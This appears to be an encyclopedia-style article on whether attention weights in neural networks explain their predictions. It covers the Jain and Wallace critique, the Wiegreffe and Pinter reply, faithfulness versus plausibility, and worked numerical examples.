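# Must an attention-based explanation be the only one that fits the prediction?

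## Attention weights and how they are read as explanations

In machine learning, attention is a way for a neural network to combine the vectors for many positions in a sequence, usually words, into a single vector. The network computes a weight for each position and uses these weights to take a weighted average of the vectors. The weights are never negative and sum to one. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) proposed attention for translation in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*. Earlier translation networks encoded a whole source sentence as one vector of fixed length and did badly on long sentences. With attention, the network computes a new weighted average of the source vectors for every word it produces.

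Attention weights are easy to display as a heat map that shades each word by its weight. Researchers often present this map as showing which words led to the prediction, but that interpretation has been disputed since 2019. Critics object that very different weights can give the same prediction, so the displayed weights can hardly explain it. Defenders answer that an explanation can be accurate without being the only one.

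### A classifier with attention

Take a program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. The classifiers that Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, examined have the usual layout:

1. A lookup table turns each word into a vector, that is, a list of numbers.
2. An encoder reads these vectors and produces one hidden vector $h_t$ for each position $t$. The encoder is typically a bidirectional LSTM, a network that runs through the text once forwards and once backwards and carries a memory along.
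3. A scoring function reduces each hidden vector to one number $s_t$. A common choice is $s_t = v^\top \tanh(W_1 h_t + W_2 Q)$, where $v$, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are parameters and $Q$ is a query vector (in question answering, the encoded question).
4. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights: $\alpha_t = e^{s_t} / \sum_k e^{s_k}$.
5. An output layer with parameters $\theta$ receives the sum $h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$ and converts it into a prediction $\hat y = \sigma(\theta \cdot h_\alpha)$, where $\sigma$ squashes the result into probabilities.

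Training adjusts all the parameters together. The training data say which reviews are positive, but they normally contain no labels for which words matter.

For example, suppose the review is "superb funny film" and the scores are 1.79, 0 and 1.10. Their exponentials are roughly 6, 1 and 3, so the weights are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Let the products $\theta \cdot h_t$, which measure how strongly each vector pushes towards "positive", be 4, 2 and 0. The weighted sum is 0.6 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.6, and the logistic function converts 2.6 into a probability of 0.93 that the review is positive.

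The heat map for this review shows "superb" darkest, "film" paler and "funny" nearly white. Most people would conclude that "superb" produced the verdict. Jain and Wallace print a real example, in which the classifier gave a long complaint about a film a score of 0.01 (firmly negative) and the word "waste" is heavily shaded. In translation, the heat map is a grid with source words along one side and translated words along the other. Bahdanau and his co-authors used these grids to check which English word the network had drawn on for each French one. They found, for instance, that "zone" lined up with "Area" in "European Economic Area", despite the different word order.

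In the toy case, "film" has the second-largest weight but contributes exactly zero to the sum. Its only effect is to take weight away from the other two words. The shading doesn't show this because it represents only $\alpha_t$, while the sum is over $\alpha_t h_t$.

### What differs in a transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the architecture that underlies today's language models. The transformer drops the recurrent encoder and uses attention throughout. For each position, it computes a separate weighted average over all positions, including that position itself. The model first derives three vectors from each position's current vector: a query, a key and a value. To calculate the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, it takes the dot products of $i$'s query with all the keys, divides them by the square root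 of the key's dimension, and applies a softmax. It then uses the weights to average the value vectors, and a further matrix maps the average back to the model's full width.

An attention head is a unit that does this with its own parameters. The original transformer has eight heads in each attention sub-layer, with six layers in its encoder and six in its decoder. BERT-base, a 2018 language model used in much of the research on attention, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads in total. Each head has a separate attention pattern for every position in the text, so a passage of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) yields 14,400 patterns. A single heat map of a transformer therefore shows either one of these patterns or an average of several.

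The heads in a layer work in parallel. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each head as adding its output to a *residual stream*, the running sum at each position of the original word vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. A word's vector can therefore bypass any given head by staying in the stream, or it can pass through other heads or through the feed-forward layers, which sit between attention layers and have no attention weights. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that self-attention might make models more interpretable, and they printed examples of heads whose patterns seemed to follow the grammar of a sentence, but a single head's pattern covers only one of these many routes.

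Value vectors differ in length, so a token's contribution depends on the length of its vector as well as its attention weight. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives an example in which a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes 2.0, twice as much as a weight of 1.0 on a vector of length 1. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the effect in BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier work had found that BERT puts very large weights on the marker that separates two passages, a token with no content of its own. When Kobayashi and colleagues multiplied each weight by the length of its vector, the marker's contribution became very small. Across heads and positions, the marker's weight and its vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the two largely cancelled. This fits an older guess that a head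 puts its weight on the marker when it has nothing useful to add, since the weights must sum to one.

Newer language models show the same thing on a larger scale. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often takes the largest weight in 98% of the heads. Researchers call such tokens attention sinks. In five open-weight models, *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that the value vector at the first position is only 5 to 30% as long as a typical one in the same head. Sinks may still affect the prediction, since *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an analysis in which they carry global information that shapes the output. But a raw heat map from such a model mostly shows a dark first token, and nobody takes that token to be the reason for the prediction. Multiplying each weight by the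 length of its value vector corrects this error, but doesn't show whether some other pattern would have given the same output.

### What the vector at a position contains

A heat map shades words, but the weights multiply vectors that already hold information from other words. Bahdanau and his co-authors designed their encoder so that each hidden vector carries information about the whole sentence, mostly from around its own word. In "not superb", the vector at "superb" may well carry the negation. A heat map that shades "superb" would then highlight a word whose usual meaning is the opposite of what the classifier used. Jain and Wallace suspected that this mixing was the main cause of the problems they found in recurrent models, since the model computes its weights from mixed vectors and the heat map then assigns them to the original words.

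Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured how much BERT mixes information from different words into the vector at each position. They calculated how strongly each vector responds to a small change in each input word, and converted the responses into shares that sum to one. A word's median share in the vector at its own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth, and 10.7% after the twelfth and last. In the last two layers, another word had a larger share than the word itself at 30% of positions.

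In the same experiments, Brunner and colleagues could still identify the original word at a position from its last-layer vector in 93% of cases, using a learned linear map and a nearest-neighbour search. The shares measure sensitivity to small changes, so 10.7% does not mean that nine tenths of the word's meaning is gone. The label under a patch of shading usually identifies the word the vector came from, but it is a poor guide to the vector's other content, which in a deep layer can be most of what it carries.

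### Faithfulness, plausibility and post-hoc explanation

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation *faithful* to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and *plausible* to the extent that people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg's example of plausibility on its own is a second network that learns from explanations written by people and then produces a sentence to go with each prediction. The sentences sound sensible because the network has learned to imitate sensible ones, but they may have no connection to the classifier's calculation. The heat map with "superb" in dark ink is also persuasive partly because it matches what a human reader would have underlined. Jacovi and Goldberg worry that a judge who sees a forecast of reoffending with a convincing explanation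 will mistake the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

The text generator is an example of *post-hoc explanation*, an explanation produced for a model that has already been trained. Many feature attributions, which score each input unit by its importance to the prediction, are also post-hoc. Attention seems different because the weights are part of the model's calculation, and some researchers have therefore treated it as "inherently interpretable". In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) argue more carefully that the weights offer partial transparency because they are an easily understood weighting of hidden vectors.

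Jacovi and Goldberg reply that a claim of inherent interpretability needs the same tests as a post-hoc method. This seems right, given the arithmetic above. The model did multiply $h_t$ by $\alpha_t$, but reading a heat map of words as an explanation also assumes that the word at position $t$ mattered to the prediction roughly in proportion to $\alpha_t$. Mixing, unequal vector lengths and routes around the head can each make that assumption false even when every weight shown is correct.

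### Two requirements on attention as explanation

Much of the dispute comes from using two different standards for when attention weights count as an explanation. To state them, let $\hat\alpha(x)$ be the attention pattern that the model computes for input $x$, and let $f(x, \alpha)$ be the prediction when we replace $\hat\alpha(x)$ with $\alpha$ and keep the hidden vectors fixed.

The **invariance requirement** is that equal predictions come with equal patterns:

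$$f(x, \alpha) = f(x, \hat\alpha(x)) \;\Rightarrow\; \alpha = \hat\alpha(x).$$

If an attention-based explanation must be the only one that fits the prediction, then a different attention pattern must change the prediction. A demand of this kind is central to Jain and Wallace's critique, and Wiegreffe and Pinter call it exclusivity. It is also called counterfactual invariance, which can be confusing because in causal machine learning that term means that a predictor's output does not change when irrelevant parts of the input do.

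The **input-sensitivity requirement** concerns changes to the words. The weights must vary with the input, so that $\hat\alpha(x) \neq \hat\alpha(x')$ for at least some pairs of inputs, and changing a heavily weighted word must affect the prediction more than changing a lightly weighted one:

$$\hat\alpha_i(x) > \hat\alpha_j(x) \;\Rightarrow\; \Delta_i(x) > \Delta_j(x).$$

Here $\Delta_t(x)$ is the size of the change in the prediction when a neutral filler replaces word $t$ and the model recomputes everything, including the attention weights. This requirement is less demanding than the invariance requirement in one respect, because it allows any number of alternative attention patterns. However, neither requirement implies the other.

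The toy review satisfies input sensitivity. Replacing "superb" with a filler whose score and push are both 0 lowers the probability from 0.93 to 0.60. Replacing "film" raises it to 0.96, and replacing "funny" lowers it to 0.92. These changes of 0.33, 0.03 and 0.01 have the same order as the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the weights themselves shift when the filler replaces "superb" or "film". But the review fails the invariance requirement, because different weights can give the same prediction. With 0.4 on "superb", 0.5 on "funny" and 0.1 on "film", the sum is still 0.4 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.6, although "funny" is now the darkest word.

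Conversely, a pattern of weights can be unique without being informative about the words. Suppose a model reads two words and always gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The review is "film dazzles", with pushes of 0 and 5, so the sum is 0.5. Any other split of the weight gives a different sum and a different prediction, so the invariance requirement holds on this input. But input sensitivity fails completely, since the weights never vary, and replacing "film" (weight 0.9) with the filler changes nothing while replacing "dazzles" (weight 0.1) moves the probability from 0.62 to 0.50.

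### Measuring the differences

Real networks' outputs nearly always differ in some decimal place, so testing for exact equality is of little use. Experimenters need to quantify how close two predictions are and how far apart two attention patterns are, and both Jain and Wallace and Wiegreffe and Pinter use the same two measures.

For predictions they use *total variation distance*, half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities of each class:

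$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_1, \hat y_2) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i |\hat y_{1i} - \hat y_{2i}|.$$

The distance runs from 0 to 1. When the filler replaces "superb", the prediction goes from (0.93, 0.07) to (0.60, 0.40), and the distance is ½ × (0.33 + 0.33) = 0.33. With two classes, the distance always equals the size of the change in either class's probability.

For attention patterns they use *Jensen-Shannon divergence*. It compares each pattern with the midpoint of the two, $\bar\alpha = (\alpha_1 + \alpha_2)/2$, and averages the results:

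$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha_1, \alpha_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}[\alpha_1 \,\|\, \bar\alpha] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}[\alpha_2 \,\|\, \bar\alpha],$$

where $\mathrm{KL}[a \,\|\, b] = \sum_t a_t \ln(a_t / b_t)$. For the patterns (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) the midpoint is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the two KL terms come to about 0.12 and 0.10, and the divergence is 0.11. The maximum is ln 2, or about 0.69, however long the text. Two patterns reach it when they have no word in common, as (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) do.

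These measures make the invariance requirement testable. A counterexample is an alternative attention pattern with a large divergence from the original and a small total variation distance between the two predictions. For text classification, Jain and Wallace set the limit on that distance at 0.01. The choice of divergence affects which patterns count as "very different", because the formula ignores what the words mean and what their vectors contain. Moving all the weight from "superb" to "the" gives a divergence of 0.69, and so does moving it to "excellent" or to a neighbouring position whose vector is almost the same after the encoder's mixing.

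## The view that different attention must give a different prediction

Wallace himself had presented attention as a source of interpretability three years before *Attention is not Explanation*. Jain and Wiegreffe recall in *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (2023) that Jain wanted to help curators find the relevant parts of documents. A curator might ask whether dextran improves the outcome compared with gelatin, get the answer "no", and want to see the passage that led to it. A heat map helps only if it highlights that passage.

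### The argument

Jain and Wallace would expect two properties if attention gave a faithful explanation. First, "attention weights should correlate with feature importance measures". Second, alternative "attention weight configurations ought to yield corresponding changes in prediction". They add that an alternative that leaves the prediction unchanged is an equally plausible explanation.

The expected correlation is close to the input-sensitivity requirement, and the expected change in prediction is the invariance requirement. The argument from invariance has four steps:

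1. Someone who offers an attention heat map as an explanation claims that the model made its prediction because it put its weight on the shaded words.
2. If that claim is true, then putting the weight on very different words would have changed the prediction. **(This premise carries the invariance requirement.)**
3. For many inputs, very different weights give practically the same prediction.
4. So for many inputs, the heat map does not explain the prediction.

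Experiments can establish premise 3, but premise 2 needs a separate argument. Jain and Wallace treat it as an intuitive property of explanations, and it is somewhat plausible. Dark shading on "superb" is informative if it tells the reader that the verdict came from that word and not from "film". If weight on "film" would have given the same verdict, the shading doesn't tell the reader this. A doctor who checks only the shaded passage of a patient's record would then be relying on a distinction that made no difference to the answer.

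Jain and Wallace word their conclusion differently in the two versions of their paper. In the conference proceedings, they conclude that weights with such alternatives "do not provide unique explanation for predictions". In a revised version, where they thank Wiegreffe and Pinter for comments, they find it "hard to argue that the original attention weights provide meaningful explanation". The first conclusion follows almost directly from premise 3, but the second follows only if an explanation must be unique to be meaningful, which the defenders deny.

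The expected correlation supports a separate argument that doesn't need premise 2. If attention weights don't correlate with other reasonable measures of a word's importance, they are probably a poor measure of it.

### The models and tasks

Jain and Wallace trained models with a single attention layer on twelve tasks. Seven are classifications with two possible answers: whether a film review is positive or negative (on two collections of reviews), whether a tweet mentions a bad reaction to a drug, whether a text is about hockey or baseball, whether a news story is world or business news, and two diagnoses from hospital discharge summaries. Four are question answering. In one, the model fills in a missing name using a CNN news story. In the other three, from a set called bAbI, it answers questions such as "Where is Sandra?" using one, two or three facts from a short invented story. The last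 task, SNLI, is language inference, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

Most of the results come from a bidirectional LSTM encoder (BiLSTM), which mixes information from the whole text into every hidden vector. For comparison, Jain and Wallace also used what they call an averaging encoder, which passes each word separately through one small layer, so the vector at "superb" contains information about that word only. They tried two scoring functions for the attention weights and got similar results with both.

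The BiLSTM news classifier reached an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.96, but in the revised version the BiLSTM for bAbI questions that require two facts answered only 48% of them correctly. Poor explanations from a model that has hardly learned its task are weak evidence about attention in general, so the classification results are more trustworthy.

### Agreement with other measures of importance

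Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights with two standard importance scores. A word's *gradient* is the rate at which the prediction changes when the word's input changes very slightly. They held the attention weights fixed while computing it, to measure how much each word matters given the attention shown in the heat map. A word's *leave-one-out* score is the total variation distance between the predictions with and without the word. To get the prediction without the word, the model runs again on the shortened text and computes new attention weights.

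They compared two sets of word scores using Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of word pairs that both sets rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. In the toy review "superb funny film", the attention weights are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Deleting "superb" changes the prediction by 0.31, deleting "film" by 0.05 and deleting "funny" by 0.004. These changes rank all three pairs of words in the same order as the weights do, so $\tau$ is 1. If the effects of "film" and "funny" were swapped, one of the three pairs would be in the opposite order and $\tau$ would fall to 0.33.

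The table gives mean values of $\tau$ from the revised version of Jain and Wallace. A range shows that the mean differs between the predicted classes.

| Task | Average length in words | Gradient, BiLSTM | Gradient, averaging encoder | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, single sentences (SST) | 19 | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| Film reviews, full length (IMDB) | 179 | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
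| Hockey or baseball | 115 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Diabetes, predicted absent | 1,858 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Diabetes, predicted present | 1,858 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| CNN questions | 761 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| bAbI, two facts | 67 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Language inference (SNLI) | 14 | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |

Across all the tasks, the mean correlation between the BiLSTM's attention weights and gradients ranges from 0.08 to 0.47, and between its weights and leave-one-out scores from 0.05 to 0.44. For the averaging encoder, the correlation with gradients ranges from 0.48 to 0.84. The proceedings version has somewhat different figures (−0.02 to 0.49 for the BiLSTM's gradients and 0.50 to 0.79 for the averaging encoder's), but the contrast between the encoders is the same. A $\tau$ of 0.38 means that about 69% of word pairs have the same order by weight as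 by gradient, compared with 50% by chance. So the weights carry some information about importance, but much less than people usually assume when they read a heat map.

A long review contains many words that hardly matter, and if their ranking is close to random, they lower $\tau$ even when attention correctly identifies the few important words. Jain and Wallace answer this objection with two comparisons. First, gradients and leave-one-out scores also rank these unimportant words, yet they agree with each other better than either agrees with attention, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average. Language inference is an exception for the leave-one-out comparison. Second, on the same texts, the correlation between attention weights and leave-one-out scores is about 0.375 higher for the averaging encoder than for the BiLSTM.

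The comparison between gradients and leave-one-out scores is a good answer. The comparison between encoders is weaker, because in an averaging encoder some of the agreement is built in. Let $p_t = \theta \cdot h_t$ be the push of word $t$ towards "positive" and $S = \sum_t \alpha_t p_t$ the weighted sum. Deleting word $t$ removes $\alpha_t p_t$ and scales the remaining weights up by $1/(1-\alpha_t)$, so the sum changes by

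$$\frac{\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t}\,(S - p_t).$$

For the averaging encoder, the effect of deleting a word includes its attention weight as a factor. If many words have a push near zero, their effects are all close to $S\alpha_t/(1-\alpha_t)$, so leave-one-out ranks them by weight even though none of them matters much. A BiLSTM has no such formula, because deleting a word also changes the vectors at the other positions. The unimportant words therefore raise $\tau$ for the averaging encoder but may still lower it for the BiLSTM.

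### Shuffling the weights

The correlations are evidence about whether the weights track importance. To test premise 3, Jain and Wallace randomly shuffled each input's attention weights among the positions, kept the hidden vectors fixed, and recomputed the prediction. They did this 100 times per input and recorded the median change.

The toy review has only six possible orderings of its weights, and they change the prediction by between 0 and 0.20, with a median of 0.06. In the real models, the median change was often very small even when a single word had most of the weight and reordering moved that weight to a random position. Those are the cases in which a heat map looks most convincing, with one dark word and little else.

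This may be the most damaging of the results for ordinary uses of heat maps, because an arbitrary rearrangement of the attention usually leaves the prediction unchanged. A few carefully constructed alternatives could have been dismissed as exceptions. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, report a preliminary parallel in small language models, where raising the attention to function words by 16–24% mostly had no effect on behaviour.

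### Searching for the most different pattern

Shuffling shows what a typical alternative does. Jain and Wallace also wanted to know how different a pattern can get before the prediction moves, so they searched for adversarial attention patterns. For each input, the search looks for $k$ patterns $\alpha^{(1)}, \dots, \alpha^{(k)}$ that maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{JSD}[\alpha^{(i)}, \hat\alpha] + \frac{1}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{JSD}[\alpha^{(i)}, \alpha^{(j)}]$$

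while every one of them keeps the prediction within a total variation distance $\epsilon$ of the original. The left-hand term rewards distance from the model's own pattern $\hat\alpha$, and the right-hand term rewards variety among the alternatives. The tolerance $\epsilon$ is 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering, where there are more possible answers and small differences across them add up.

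In practice, the search begins with a heavy penalty in place of a strict limit. An optimiser adjusts the weights step by step, and the penalty applies whenever a prediction moves beyond the tolerance. Jain and Wallace then discard any pattern that still breaks the limit and record the largest divergence among the rest. That number measures how far the heat map could change without a noticeable change in the output.

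The main illustration in "Attention is not Explanation" is a negative film review. The reviewer wonders whether to leave or go to sleep, and then writes "what a waste of time". The model's own attention pattern highlights "waste". The adversarial pattern puts the weight on other words, including "was", but the score is still 0.01. Randomly shuffling the weights changes this prediction by a median of only 0.006, and the correlation between weights and gradients is 0.29.

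The example is effective because nobody would accept "was" as the reason for a negative verdict. Both heat maps fit the prediction equally well, so only plausibility favours the one that highlights "waste". In the revised version, Jain and Wallace add that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible. In the proceedings version, they make only the safer claim that the original map is misleading insofar as a different one would have given an equivalent prediction.

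The review is one of a significant number of inputs for which the search found attention patterns that hardly overlapped with the original, with divergences close to the maximum of 0.69. Such patterns were only slightly harder to find when the original concentrated on a single word, and every dataset had many inputs with one heavily weighted word and a very different alternative pattern.

The tolerance is less strict than it looks for predictions near 0 or 1. A score of 0.01 corresponds to a weighted sum of about −4.6. A pattern that moves the sum to −6 lowers the score to 0.0025, a change of less than 0.01, and any other pattern that moves the score closer to 0 also changes it by less than 0.01. The search therefore accepts some patterns that considerably change the weighted sum, and with it the model's internal evidence. This hardly matters to a user who sees only the verdict and its probability.

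### Where attention behaved as hoped

The clearest exception is the diabetes task. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a great deal, and the search found only alternatives fairly close to the original pattern. When the model predicted no diabetes, the search found very different alternatives, as it did in most other tasks.

Jain and Wallace conjecture that a few words in a discharge summary are strong evidence of diabetes. Moving attention weight off those words removes the evidence, so the prediction drops. In a summary without such words, the weight can move from one uninformative word to another without changing the prediction. If this is right, the invariance requirement nearly holds when the evidence is in a few places and nothing else in the text can replace it. A long film review is the opposite case, since the reviewer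 usually expresses the same opinion many times. The diabetes model has the same BiLSTM encoder as the others, so the mixing of words in the hidden vectors can't be the only reason the requirement fails for them.

This exception also exposes a weakness in the correlation test. Jain and Wallace say that attention agrees better with the importance scores in the diabetes and drug-reaction tasks because a few words are telling. But in the revised figures, the correlation with gradients is 0.38 for predicted diabetes, lower than the 0.47 for predicted absence and about the same as for film reviews. So $\tau$ is ordinary for the class in which changing the attention did change the prediction. This is probably because the summaries average almost 2,000 words. A few decisive words account for a tiny share of the word pairs that $\tau$ compares, so $\tau$ depends very little on whether attention ranks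 those words correctly.

The averaging encoder is the other exception. Its weights correlate far better with gradients and leave-one-out scores, as one would expect if the BiLSTM's mixing of words causes much of the trouble. With an averaging encoder, the weight shown on a word does at least apply to that word, but this doesn't make the pattern of weights unique. The toy review works like an averaging encoder and has a perfect $\tau$ of 1, yet it breaks the invariance requirement.

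Jain and Wallace leave open whether other forms of attention could work. They consider *hard* or *sparse* attention, in which the model selects a few words and ignores the rest, more promising because the design ensures that the selected words produce the output. They also suggest training the weights on words that people have marked as reasons.

### Which form of the claim survives

Jain and Wallace don't treat gradients or leave-one-out scores as ground truth, and they admit that any threshold for a "good enough" correlation is subjective. They also allow that attention may agree well with these scores on the top few words, which are the ones people look at in a heat map. Given these limits, the low correlations are a reason for caution. They show that attention with a BiLSTM differs from two other measures, but not which of the three is closest to how the model works.

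A more serious concession by Jain and Wallace is that the model's own scoring function might be very unlikely to produce the alternative weights, which the experiments insert by hand. Wiegreffe and Pinter built much of their reply on this point. The concession weakens any suggestion that the model could easily have attended to "was", but it doesn't affect the narrower finding that, with the hidden vectors fixed, the prediction doesn't determine the weights. Jain later agreed that researchers should study the whole attention model and not a single heat map, but he asked why they then keep showing heat maps for a handful of examples.

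Jain and Wallace weaken their argument most when they concede that a prediction may have several good explanations. One of the bAbI stories in their paper's appendix reads: "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden." The question is where Sandra is, and an adversarial attention pattern changes the prediction by only 0.003. Since "garden" appears twice, weight on either occurrence might well be enough for the right answer, and a heat map that shades only one would be incomplete but not false. Jain and Wallace would prefer a model to highlight all the plausible explanations in such a case, but they accept that someone else may reasonably settle for one that is sufficient.

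Anyone who accepts a sufficient explanation rejects premise 2. For them, finding a second attention pattern that gives the same prediction doesn't show that the first explains nothing. Concluding that attention weights are not a meaningful explanation would also require evidence that the displayed weights misrepresent what the model did.

The weaker conclusion does not depend on premise 2. For many inputs to these recurrent models, very different attention patterns are compatible with the same prediction, so a heat map and a prediction together don't establish that the model needed the highlighted words rather than others. Jain stated the result this way in 2023, under the label "uniqueness". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise describes attention as not uniquely identified by the model's output, and *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) concludes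 that observing one pattern does not prove that it is necessary or the only valid explanation.

In the same retrospective with Wiegreffe, Jain granted that he and Wallace had assumed explanations must be faithful without making this clear enough. He also agreed that a prediction can have several valid causes. He still objected that a heat map may not show which of these causes the model used.

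## The view that attention need only be one explanation among several

Yuval Pinter answered the conference version of "Attention is not Explanation" in a 2019 Medium post. Sarthak Jain and Sarah Wiegreffe list its main complaints: "explanation" can mean many things, rank correlation is not always the right measure, the comparison lacked baselines, and swapping attention patterns by hand is not the same as changing the model that computes them. Jain replied in a post of his own, and he and Wallace revised their paper. Pinter and Wiegreffe then developed the argument into "Attention is not not Explanation", which responds to the revised version.

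Wiegreffe and Pinter call the correlation experiments convincing and do not dispute them. They object instead to the invariance requirement. They mean the double negative in their title, "Attention is not not Explanation", literally, claiming that Jain and Wallace have not ruled out attention as an explanation.

### Attention weights come from a trained part of the model

Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that the scoring function, the encoder and the output layer depend on each other because they are trained together. Jain and Wallace keep the hidden vectors and the output layer, but discard the scoring function and substitute other attention weights. Yet the reason to think attention might explain something was that the model had learned, through the scoring function, which words to weight. A pattern of weights that no trained scoring function would produce is hardly a rival account of what the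 model does.

In the toy review "superb funny film", weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 give the same prediction as the original 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. To produce the new weights itself, the classifier would need a scoring function that gives "funny" a higher score than "superb". It would then apply the same function to every other review, including "tries to be funny and fails", where extra weight on "funny" might change the prediction from negative to positive. Jain and Wallace's search avoids this constraint because it sets the weights separately for each of the 4,356 reviews in the IMDB test set, which average about 179 words.

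Wiegreffe and Pinter add that it is easy to find alternative attention weights for a binary classifier. Its prediction is a single number, and a typical IMDB review has 179 weights that can be adjusted to match it. They note that the CNN questions, which have many possible answers, were much harder to manipulate by shuffling the weights. In the adversarial patterns that Jain and Wallace print for question answering, attention also tends to move to another word of the right type, a milder change than moving from "waste" to "was".

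Jain and Wallace had conceded the point about the scoring function, but Jain reasonably asked in reply why researchers then show heat maps of single examples at all. A heat map shows one pattern for one text and gives no information about the function that produced it.

The argument is strong against the adversarial search but weaker against the shuffling experiment, because nobody optimised the shuffled patterns to preserve the prediction. The freedom to choose 179 weights explains why a search succeeds, but not why randomly shuffling them so often makes little difference to the prediction.

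### "An explanation" or "the explanation"

Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue, under the heading "Existence does not Entail Exclusivity", that people who show attention weights offer them as *an* explanation, and that a second explanation does not make the first false or meaningless. They therefore reject premise 2 of the argument from invariance, the claim that if the heat map were right, very different weights would have changed the prediction.

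Whether the rejection succeeds depends on what "explanation" means, and Wiegreffe and Pinter discuss two meanings. Under one, an explanation need only be plausible. Pinter's post compared this to people inventing justifications for their actions after the fact. Several explanations can be plausible at once, so an explanation doesn't have to be unique, and the proper test is to ask people whether they find it plausible. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that Jain and Wallace did not do this. Wiegreffe and Pinter did not do it either, but they list it as future work.

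On the other meaning, an explanation must be faithful. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that the exclusivity requirement is well defined here and worth testing. If a model can produce diverse sets of attention weights for the same prediction, they write, then attention analysis does not capture the relationship between inputs and outputs that the model uses. They are more direct in their conference slides, where they list the condition that "models' explanations are exclusive" under "faithful explainability".

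Read literally, they defend non-unique attention as a plausible explanation but accept that it is fair to require a faithful explanation to be unique. Jain and Wallace had meant faithfulness all along, so if there were nothing more to the argument, the two sides would hardly disagree about the principle.

But the paper also contains the start of a better defence. Wiegreffe and Pinter remark that although the output layer could reach the same prediction in various ways, the model still uses one specific weighting. Suppose two streets lead to the station and someone walks down one of them. An account of the walk that names that street is correct even though the other street also leads there. Likewise, the toy classifier could have reached its sum of 2.6 with other sets of weights, but it used 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. On this view, a record of the weights can be faithful without being unique, a position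 the slides rule out.

This version must answer Jain's remaining objection, that attention may not show which of several valid causes the model used. The weights correctly record how the model combined its hidden vectors, but they may not show which words it relied on, because the encoder has already mixed the words together. In his post, he asked why anyone would expect attention to line up with input words after that step. Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiments bear on both this question and how easily attention can change.

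### Models that do not need attention

One can ask whether a model needs attention before asking whether attention explains its predictions. To test this, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same BiLSTM classifier with its attention frozen to uniform weights, so each word in a 100-word text gets a weight of 0.01. They used six of Jain and Wallace's binary tasks and measured performance by F1 score.

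On AG News (world or business news), the score was 0.964 with learned attention and 0.960 with uniform weights. The scores were also close on hockey or baseball (0.942 against 0.934) and on the single-sentence film reviews in SST (0.831 against 0.822). Learned attention helped more on IMDB (0.902 against 0.879), anemia (0.938 against 0.899) and diabetes (0.775 against 0.706).

They conclude that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and drop the two news tasks from the rest of the paper. Shuffling attention weights that have no effect shouldn't change the predictions, so these tasks can't show that useful attention fails to explain. The exclusion also matters for Jain and Wallace's other evidence, because the hockey or baseball task had the weakest correlations of any of their tasks. The cutoff is a little loose, though, since SST stays in as a borderline case with a gain of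 0.009, while hockey or baseball is dropped with a gain of 0.008.

This defence does not help anyone who has published a heat map of a news classifier. Its proponents agree with the critics that the map explains little, and disagree only about whether to generalise from it. The defence also does not overturn the shuffling result on IMDB, where attention does help.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's own argument about trained parts also limits what this test can show. The uniform model is a different model, whose encoder could learn to work with a plain average. Its good score shows that a model can do the task without learned attention, but a classifier trained with attention may still depend on it.

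### Variation between training runs

Jain and Wallace report large divergences between original and adversarial attention patterns, but these are hard to interpret without knowing how much attention varies anyway. Training starts from random parameters, so a different random seed gives a somewhat different model. To measure this variation, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models per task from different seeds and compared their attention patterns with those of the ordinarily trained base model.

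On SST, the attention patterns were surprisingly stable across seeds. On diabetes, they varied a great deal across seeds for summaries without the diagnosis. This makes Jain and Wallace's very different patterns for the same class less impressive, since ordinary retraining can change the attention weights a lot without any adversary.

This is a reasonable correction to the adversarial experiment, but an odd defence of heat maps. If a model is routinely retrained and then gives a doctor the same verdict with different words shaded, the doctor has some reason to distrust both heat maps. Jain and Wiegreffe acknowledged in 2023 that high variation between seeds can count against using attention weights as faithful explanations. A defender can still reply that two training runs produce two models, which may have reached the verdict in different ways, so each heat map could be right about its own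 model.

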